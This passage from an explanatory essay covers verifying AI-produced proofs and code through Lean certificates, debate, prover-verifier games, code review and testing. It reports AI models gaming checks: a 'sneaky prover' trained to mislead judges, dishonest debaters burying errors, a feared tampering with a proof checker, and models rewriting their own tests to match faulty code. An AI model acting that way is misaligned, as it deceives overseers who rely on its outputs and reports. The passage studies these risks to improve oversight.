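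Forecasts are different because the events they predict haven't happened yet. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of a dangerous low this month, the figure can't be proved wrong by whether or not a low occurs. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether lows follow a 20% forecast about one time in five, and that record is evidence about the model more than about this patient.

A biopsy can sometimes confirm a diagnosis almost as firmly as a multiplication can be checked. Often, though, the doctor has only symptoms that fit several illnesses, and the confirming test may be slow, risky or nonexistent. No procedure can confirm a value judgement. If an AI recommends accepting more high readings in exchange for fewer dangerous lows, a reader can check the facts behind the recommendation but cannot prove that the trade is right for this patient.

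An explanation often contains both kinds of claim, and it helps to separate them. The arithmetic of an insulin dose is easy to verify, but the patient's sensitivity of 40 is an estimate and the target of 100 is partly a choice.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, an explanation of a historical event came with a certificate, which is unusual. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures in 2000. Each depends on a *seed*, a string of 20 bytes that a fixed procedure scrambles to produce part of the curve's equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to plant a weakness.

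Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best earlier explanation of the curves' seeds. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had supposedly made them from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The story came from people close to the events and included a named person and a plausible motive. But nobody could find the sentence, so nobody could confirm the story, and it turned out to be wrong.

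Anthropic's model Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. For the widely used curve P-256, anyone can follow the account in four steps:

1. Start the generator with the number 871696354, which is how computers record 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Generate bytes one at a time and take them in groups of 20.
3. Try each group as a seed, and reject it if the resulting curve is not valid.
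4. Compare the 1,842nd group with the seed that NIST published.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes verifying the claim with his own version of the program before paying the bounty he had offered for the answer three years earlier.

The match can't plausibly be luck. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Allowing 10,000 groups for each second gives some 630 billion candidates, whereas 20 bytes can take about 10^48 values. The chance that a false account of this form would match a given seed by accident is below one in 10^36, and this account produces several seeds. The likelihood ratio is therefore extremely large, and it doesn't depend on how convincing Claude's explanation sounds.

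The rerun doesn't explain why NIST published only about half of the valid seeds that the procedure yields, and Valsorda and the Anthropic team found no good reason for it. A skeptic could still argue that the NSA picked among the valid seeds or chose when to start the clock. Valsorda responds by calculating how many choices the NSA would have had. Picking any second in two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates gives barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion choices. The known technique for planting a weakness would have needed about 70 bits, or around a trillion times as many choices. The part of the account that can be checked therefore limits how much harm the unexplained part could hide.

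### A proof nobody has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to check. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a person reading one line a second without stopping would need five months to finish it.

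Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to do the same thing, accepted the proof without reading it. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports compiling the code on a 96-core machine and running a standard checking program on it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* explains that this program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared Lean library. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms. In case Claude had tampered with the checker, Buzzard had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he inspected those lines, about 100 in all, himself.

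People had to check about a hundred lines instead of 13 million. Accepting the proof depends on the theorem's statement being the intended one and on Lean being sound, which are separate questions, but not on Claude being honest or anyone following the argument.

The result did little to change anyone's mind about Fermat. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and he writes that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work. It matters for acceptance decisions because the same procedure works for a theorem that nobody has reason to believe yet. Mathematicians have begun to use it that way. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes researchers who study the equations of fluid flow using Lean proofs to claim results before they had a readable account of them. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because the Lean check had not finished.

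Acceptance of this kind doesn't bring understanding, which people need when they have to maintain or adapt something, even if they have no doubt that it is correct. Buzzard still plans to build a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will build one. The Next Web reports that the code can't go into Mathlib as it stands, because the library does not accept AI reviews and its human reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code.

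### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month later OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

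None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a machine-checked version, as Buzzard confirms in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This is weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out, because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code. A single mistake occurring at random would probably have been in one of those anyway. The better reason to trust a Lean proof is that a sign error that breaks a step makes that step fail the check.

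The episode also doesn't give an error rate for the other manuscripts without Lean code, because three withdrawals in a day show how quickly people found one mistake but not how many were left to find.

A paper can also have Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Buzzard counts 290 of the release's theorems as having code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every result. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was sharing formal versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Readers would be mistaken to assume that the code verifies everything in a paper, much as the doctors in the last section may have assumed that a citation supported everything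 on the page.

Buzzard adds that people had not yet systematically run the necessary tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Even when a certificate makes checking easy, someone still has to run the check.

### Training models to be checkable

Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Researchers have tried to reverse this by rewarding a model for answers that a weaker checker can judge correctly.

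In a *prover-verifier game*, one model writes solutions and a smaller one judges them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained the prover in two roles on primary-school mathematics problems with known answers. It earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct in its "helpful" role or incorrect in its "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle, so that the verifier was repeatedly trained on the most deceptive solutions the prover could produce.

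The verifier became harder to fool. More importantly, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no people had taken part in the training. When a model was trained only for correctness, its solutions became harder for people to check. However, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as that model.

The experiment's worrying result is that people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The same game can therefore produce both a model whose solutions are easy to check and one that is skilled at misleading people, and a user can't tell from a solution which role the model has learned. The method also needs problems with known answers to assign rewards, and people need it least for those problems.

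*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, a method intended to work without known answers. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each earns a reward for winning. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge needs to follow only the exchange that settles the dispute. In the insulin case, one model would defend 2.75 units, and the other would only have to point to the "mmol/L" on the meter's display.

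Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates to read and 60% without them. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Judges could also see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. This verified a small part of each argument, which probably explains some of the benefit.

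Results are more mixed when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate consistently beat having one model argue for an answer that might be right or wrong. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it had no consistent advantage over the judge alone on the other tasks.

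A dishonest debater can still mislead a weaker judge, either through rhetoric or by hiding an error in a long argument. Suppose the debater supports a false conclusion with a hundred plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step. If the judge has time to check only one step and picks it at random, there is a 99% chance that the step is sound, and the honest debater then seems to be objecting without reason.

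In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe a debate in which one model breaks a claim into steps and its opponent assigns each step a probability of being true, instead of having to name the faulty one. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The theorem assumes idealised debaters, and a long argument about a drug dose or a flight computer may well not meet that condition. A judge in such a case is safer asking for a certificate or a test on the code itself.

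## What human and AI code review can find

Most code has no certificate, but usually someone other than the author has read the change and approved adding it to the project. Programmers call the reading *code review* and the adding *merging*.

A reviewer works out what a code change does, compares that with what it is supposed to do, and looks for cases the author left out. Working out what the change does requires only the code. The comparison also requires a statement of intent, which often comes from the author's description. To find missing cases, the reviewer has to think of something that the material under review doesn't show.

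A careful reader of the insulin routine would probably notice a missing cap, or a plus sign where the formula needs a minus. The unit error is much harder to see because the line that computes (glucose − target) / sensitivity matches the formula. To catch it, a reviewer would have to know that some meters report mmol/L, that the clinic's patients may own such meters, and that nothing converts the reading before it reaches the routine. The first fact is common knowledge in diabetes care, but the others concern the clinic and code outside the change. A nurse who can't program may be more likely to ask about units than a programmer who has never used a meter.

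Researchers have measured human review for decades, mostly in a slower and more formal version than today's. Inspections of code and design documents found 57% of defects on average, according to a figure cited in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009). In that paper's own experiment, reviewers found about 43% of the defects when they read as they liked and 35% when they followed a checklist. The difference was not significant. Reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review found, according to the history in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). These figures are old, but even formal inspection missed more than two fifths of defects on average.

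### METR's merge study

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on whether AI-written code that passes its tests would also pass review. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes for real problems in open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

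Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below their test score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

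Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. In a dose routine, these last faults matter much less, since untidy code can still give the right dose. The 24-point gap therefore does not measure the rate of dangerous defects.

METR acknowledges that the result has limits. Each model had one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers lacked their usual automated checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and today's models may do much better.

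The 68% figure is less likely to become outdated. The maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had previously accepted. They rated most of the 47 changes as nearly ready to merge, so much of the disagreement was probably about polish. Even so, whether a change gets approved depends a good deal on who reviews it and when.

### Reviewing at volume

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, whereas reviewers at a company have a queue of changes to get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company where the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

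Comments also became less common in the remaining human review. The share of changes with at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The record of an approval without comment doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the change, or whether they read it at all.

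In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found a different trend in public projects. More than half of the merged changes written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, 40.1% of the agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

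Whether AI code gets independent review more or less often than human code depends on whether the developer who requested the code counts as its reviewer or its author. For an acceptance decision, it seems safer to count them as the author, because someone who forgot about mmol/L units when writing the request will probably forget them again when reading the result.

Reviewers say they are more cautious about AI-written changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with review experience how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for four of the eight kinds of change.

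| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gaps are upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently. The largest gap is for changes that are supposed to leave the code's behavior the same, which is hard to confirm by reading and which ordinary tests may not settle. Hardly anyone would accept security code on passing checks alone, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But these are stated intentions, and people at the company above may well have given similar answers while approving changes without comment.

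### What happens after merging

If reviewers miss more errors in AI-written code than in human-written code, the AI-written code should need more fixes later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. The changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest when they were merged, so reviewers had little basis for telling them apart.

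The results also vary by product. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers reversed 11.5% of human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. The agents date from the first half of 2025 or a little earlier. People chose which tasks to give them, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

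Even the direction of such findings can depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 analyses of how long about 854,000 lines of merged code lasted before someone modified them. When the team treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single edit can rewrite a thousand lines, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. When the team grouped lines by project to account for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, no more than chance would produce. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and this result was more stable.

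These measures would give little assurance about a dose routine, because developers modify good code when needs change, and a line with a unit error could survive unmodified for years.

### AI reviewers

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran the most recent test of AI reviewers, reported in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*. Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, which develops a tool that uses AI to review every change. They collected 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

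More effort helped. The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. No combination of model and effort accepted fewer than 45%.

Across all nine combinations, the AI reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and correct changes in 288 of 315 (91%). An approval was therefore about 1.6 times as likely for a correct change as for a wrong one. By the stricter tests, about one in six of the Django changes that pass the benchmark is wrong. At that rate, an AI approval raises the probability that a change is correct from 83% to about 89%, and a rejection lowers it to about 50%.

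These changes were unusually hard to judge because the wrong ones had all passed a set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Without those 32, the study no longer supports the claim that higher effort helps. It is still good evidence that a recent model's approval is weak support for code that has already passed ordinary tests.

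*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models on 174 changes, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by the usefulness of its comments would have badly overestimated how many defects it caught.

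Detection rates also look much better when researchers plant the defects. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scored five models on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding defects and avoiding false reports. The models scored 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real changes, and did far worse on large changes than on small ones. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), eight models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects, but they also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most of these changes. Most of the objections to these changes named real weaknesses, so not all were false alarms.

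False alarms make up a larger share of an AI reviewer's rejections when fewer programs are defective. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates that 35% to 59% of rejections would fall on correct code if 10% of programs are defective, and 12% to 27% if 30% are defective, depending on how strictly one defines "correct". The estimates apply to short functions and a prompt that asks the reviewer to explain the fault and propose a fix. Asking only for a verdict produced fewer false alarms, but it gives a developer less to check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models frequently reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

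The experiments closest to the insulin case are in Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026). Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, every time it reviewed them. It did less well on code that broke a rule from a professional field when the code did not mention the rule. One function estimated interest rates using straight-line interpolation, where the market convention is logarithmic interpolation. Claude reviewed it five times, questioned whether the data was sorted, and declared the code correct each time.

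In another case, the code had swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews described the swapped values as correct. Google's Gemini caught the swap every time, but all four AI tools that Zietsman tested missed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. The experiments are tiny and Zietsman chose the bugs to make the point, but the results agree with the older finding about expertise, that reviewers catch violations of the rules they know.

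In the first version of the test on professional rules, comments in the code accidentally included the correct rule, and Zietsman had to remove them because they gave the reviewer something to compare the code with. A clinic can use this effect by writing "meters may send mg/dL or mmol/L" next to the dose routine before asking for a review. A current model may well account for both units without the comment, but it can't determine which meters the patients have.

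AI reviewers find real vulnerabilities in widely used software, but they have also swamped maintainers with false reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts that the project behind the data-transfer tool curl permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated reports drove the share of genuine reports below 5%. In the paper's own work, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been instructed to argue against it. A single test on the software showed that the flaw did not exist. Maintainers can ask for such a test with every report, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real whatever the agents conclude.

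### Leaving the code unread

Some developers ask why anyone should read the code if review finds so little. In February 2026 StrongDM, a company that makes security software, described a "software factory" with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) explains that people write specifications, along with scenarios that each describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish. AI agents write the code, but many of the scenarios are stored where those agents can't see them. Other agents then act out the scenarios thousands of times an hour, using working copies of services such as Slack, and a model estimates how often the result would satisfy a user.

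Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, took a similar position in July 2026. He wrote that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", and to surround the agents with tests and quality checks instead. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reports that he has since walked back his use of that system.

Seemann first reacted to Martin by wondering how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then conceded that reading was never foolproof either, since people miss errors even in systematic inspections. He compares the question to self-driving cars, which need only be better than human drivers. He sees no inherent barrier to software without human readers reaching that point, but he doesn't claim that it has.

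Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM uses the same kind of technology to write the code and to judge it, so both may miss the same problems. It also warns that when the software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Willison is more sympathetic but questions the cost, because StrongDM suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI.

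Seemann is right to compare StrongDM's method with review as people actually do it, including the silent approvals. But he leaves out that the method also has to catch the errors that reading the code would have caught. Willison's account gives no defect rate for StrongDM's software, so we can't tell whether the method does.

For the insulin routine, one scenario in which a meter sends 10.0 mmol/L would expose an error that most readers of the code would miss. But thinking of that scenario takes the same knowledge as spotting the error by reading. Involving someone who knows the clinic's meters may therefore matter more here than having someone read the code. Reading does have one advantage over scenarios, because a person who sees a variable called "glucose" might wonder what unit it is in without having planned to.

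### What a review record is evidence of

A typical review record gives a name, a date and a verdict. By itself, this is good evidence of who accepted the change, which helps settle who is answerable, but it is much weaker evidence about the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes by AI agents that maintainers had merged as performance improvements, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, found 27 merged changes that had introduced new warnings from a security scanner. The maintainers may have judged the warnings harmless or may never have checked for them.

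A review record is more useful if it lists what the reviewer compared the code with, which inputs they tried and what they asked. Anyone can repeat a test recorded as "Entered 10.0 mmol/L and got 7 units". A reviewer could write "Looks good", or a long list of helpful comments about style, after almost any amount of checking.

The clinic can also measure how well its reviewers detect faults. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to test AI reviewers on known defects before relying on them, and the same method works for people. The clinic could plant faults in some copies of the routine, mix them with sound copies, and count how many of each the reviewers approve. Suppose they approve 95% of the sound copies and 20% of the faulty ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which would raise the clinic's confidence that the routine is sound from 90% to about 97.7%. Real faults may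 be harder to find than planted ones, so 97.7% is probably too high. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

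## What passing tests shows

A test consists of an input, a run of the code on that input, and an oracle, which is a way to judge whether the result is right. For the insulin routine, a tester might enter the sample patient's 60 g of carbohydrate, glucose reading of 180 mg/dL and 1 unit of active insulin, then compare the result with the 7 units a nurse worked out by hand.

Passing this test rules out any fault that would have changed the answer. A routine that added the active insulin instead of subtracting it would return 9 units and fail. A routine with no cap would pass, because the correct dose of 7 units is below the 10-unit cap. A routine with two errors that cancel out would also pass, such as one that halves the correction and ignores active insulin.

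With one patient's settings fixed, every whole gram of carbohydrate from 0 to 200, every glucose reading from 20 to 600 mg/dL and every tenth of a unit of active insulin from 0 to 20 make about 23 million combinations. A laptop can run them all in minutes, but it is harder to know the correct output for each one. Testing techniques therefore differ in their oracles, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, as well as in how they choose inputs.

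### Techniques for the dose routine

The test above is an example test, which uses an answer somebody already knows. A nurse can check example tests without reading any code, but people tend to pick ordinary cases. Boundary tests add the points where a rule starts or stops applying, where programmers often make mistakes. With glucose on target and no active insulin, meals of 99, 100 and 101 g should give 9.9, 10 and 10 units. A meal of 120 g with 1 active unit should also give 10, since 12 − 1 is still above the 10-unit cap. A routine that applies the cap before subtracting the active insulin would pass the first three tests but fail the fourth by returning 9.

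Property-based testing doesn't need an answer for each input. The tester states a rule that should always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For the dose routine, the rules might be:

- The dose is between 0 and 10 units.
- More carbohydrate never lowers the dose.
- The same glucose level gives the same dose in either unit.

The last rule would expose the unit error within a few tries, but only if somebody thought of the rule. Checking outputs against rules is also a weaker test than comparing them with known answers. A routine that gave everybody 5 units would satisfy all three rules, so the clinic would still need some worked examples.

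Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly corrupted inputs and usually checks only that the program doesn't crash. Testers often add sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory, to catch errors that wouldn't otherwise crash it. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how an OpenAI model set up a fuzzing campaign against zlib, a widely used compression library. The company estimates that the work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks.

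Even deciding whether to report a crash takes some judgement. The model found one that a program could trigger only by using zlib in an extremely unlikely way, and did not report it. Trail of Bits attributes much of the campaign's value to a strict definition of what counted as a finding.

Fuzzing the dose routine might reveal that an empty reading crashes it, but it would miss the unit error because 2.75 is a valid number. For the same reason, it would have missed the fault in the 13 insulin apps that treated a missing reading as zero.

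Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and reports any disagreement. The second implementation acts as the oracle, so the clinic could compare all 23 million combinations without asking a nurse. But the comparison misses any fault the two share. If both programs wrongly assume mg/dL, both return 2.75 units and the test passes.

### Measuring a test suite

Testers often judge a set of tests by its *coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests run. Suppose the clinic lowers the cap from 10 units to 5 for patients who are children or have kidney disease. Each patient below eats the meal from the earlier example, for which the uncapped dose is 7 units.

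| Test | Child | Kidney disease | Expected dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 5 |
| 2 | No | No | 7 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 5 |

*Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every line. Test 1 alone runs them all, including the line that lowers the cap. *Branch coverage* requires each decision to be both true and false at some point in the tests, so it also needs test 2. Both tests would still pass if a typing error had disabled the kidney condition, because neither patient has kidney disease.

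*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which aviation rules require for the most critical flight software, would expose that error. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the patient is a child, and tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether the patient has kidney disease, so these three tests are enough. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

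All three tests use mg/dL, so a suite can reach full MC/DC and still miss the unit error. The routine runs the same lines for 10.0 as for 180. It has no line that converts the reading, and coverage measures only the lines that exist. Coverage also doesn't depend on the oracle, so a suite that runs every line scores 100% even if it never checks a result.

*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests would catch an error. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives and the tester has found a gap. Take a suite with only the sample patient's test. Changing the minus before the active insulin to a plus gives 9 units, so the test kills that mutant. Changing the cap from 10 to 100 still gives 7, so that mutant survives, and the tester learns that nothing checks the cap. (Some mutants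 are harmless. No test can kill one that changes "if the dose is above 10, return 10" to "if the dose is 10 or more, return 10".)

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a way to automate the next step. One model writes the tests, a second model gets the list of surviving mutants and writes tests to kill them, and the two repeat this until no more mutants die. Running the tests shows whether they kill each mutant, so no model judges the result.

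A high mutation score would still not show the clinic that the routine handles units correctly. The mutation tool alters only existing code, and the routine has no unit conversion to alter.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) examined how these measures perform when AI models write both the code and the tests. Five of the smaller current models wrote about 233,000 solutions to programming exercises, of which 73,785 were faulty. The team set aside 43,272 faults that almost any test would trigger. From the rest, it kept the fault that was hardest to expose for each exercise and model, 6,066 in all. It then assembled suites of AI-written tests that scored as highly on each measure as the available tests allowed.

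| Suite chosen to maximise | Faults that produced a wrong output during testing |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

The suites detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. In nearly all the other cases where a fault produced a wrong output, the test passed because its expected answer was wrong. The choice of measure made little difference. Hamidi and colleagues also suggest that models make different kinds of mistakes from those that mutation tools insert, so a good mutation score may mean less for AI-written code than for human code.

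The 1% to 2% detection rate doesn't apply to AI-written code in general, because the team chose hard faults and half of the original solutions came from prompts it had deliberately made vague, incomplete or contradictory. Even a careful tester could not always work out the right answer from such a prompt. But the clinic's request was also incomplete, since it didn't mention mmol/L.

### When a model tests its own code

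A model that writes tests after reading faulty code tends to base them on what the code does, errors included. For the insulin routine, it might enter 10.0, work through the code's formula and record 2.75 as the expected dose. The test passes, and would fail if somebody corrected the unit error.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect using the same five models. They collected faulty programs the models had written, excluding any that failed more than half of the reference tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote before any code, from the task description alone. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

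At a detection rate of 14%, 86% of these faulty programs pass. Even if correct code always passed, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.86, or about 1.16. This is slightly less than the 1.19 for the convincing explanation in the invented example at the start. Writing the tests first raises the ratio to 1.33. The programs left out of the experiment had more obvious faults, so a pass is stronger evidence against faults of that kind.

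Tests written by a model are a weaker check if the model can also change them. *LLMLOOP* (2026) presents a system that generates Java code and tests, and sends failures back to the model. When one of the model's own tests fails, the model may change the code, the test or both. This is partly sensible, because the test may well be wrong. But the loop ends when the code and tests agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. *LLMLOOP* can also use tests supplied from outside, which it treats as correct, so they provide a check that the model can't change.

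Hiding the code helps a little. When Hamidi and colleagues gave a model only the task description and an input known to expose the fault, and asked it for the correct output, detection rose by about 6.6 points on average. The remaining failures show how much detection depends on the description. If the clinic's request refers to "glucose" without a unit, a model may assume mg/dL in both the tests and the code, whichever it writes first.

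### Failing before and passing after

A test that has never failed may be unable to fail. Programmers check for this by running a new test on the old code, where it should fail, and again after the change, when it should pass. To test a correction to the unit error, they would enter 10.0 mmol/L and check that the result is 7 units. The old routine returns 2.75, so the test fails.

The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that when automated tools discard every test that fails on the current code, they can discard the tests that expose its defects.

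The September 2026 study *Merged, Not Measured* examined 30 merged performance fixes, nine of which gave no real speed-up. The tests attached to the fixes were little help in spotting those nine. The tests could be run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of them they passed there too. One fix for a web-building tool came with a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a task the old code finished in about 41 microseconds, so the program could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

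A test that passes both before and after a change can still check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Such *regression tests* are useful for a speed improvement, which should leave every result the same, but they can't show that the change achieved its purpose. Many of these fixes also needed better regression tests, because 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways the description didn't mention, on inputs the tests never tried. One replaced a slow search with a faster one that missed keys stored in descending order.

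Full test coverage didn't show that a fix worked here either. The attached tests ran every relevant changed line in ten of the fixes, and eight of those ten failed to deliver the improvement, compared with four of the other twenty. The fully covered fixes were mostly changes of one to five lines, which are easy to cover and seldom speed anything up, so the difference doesn't mean that coverage does harm. The researchers chose small, self-contained fixes that they could run, so the failure rate of nine in 30 may be higher than the general rate.

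A new routine has no earlier version on which to confirm that its tests fail. Mutation testing can instead supply faulty versions of the routine, called mutants, on which the tests should fail. Neither method checks whether the expected answer is correct. A test that wrongly expects 6 units instead of 7 also fails on the old routine, then passes on a new one that has the same error.

### When the tests are wrong

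Public coding benchmarks show how often tests can be faulty even after expert review. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, which METR later used for its merge study. Each problem's tests came from the open-source project's own fix and included regression tests as well as tests that failed before the fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an OpenAI model had not solved them consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

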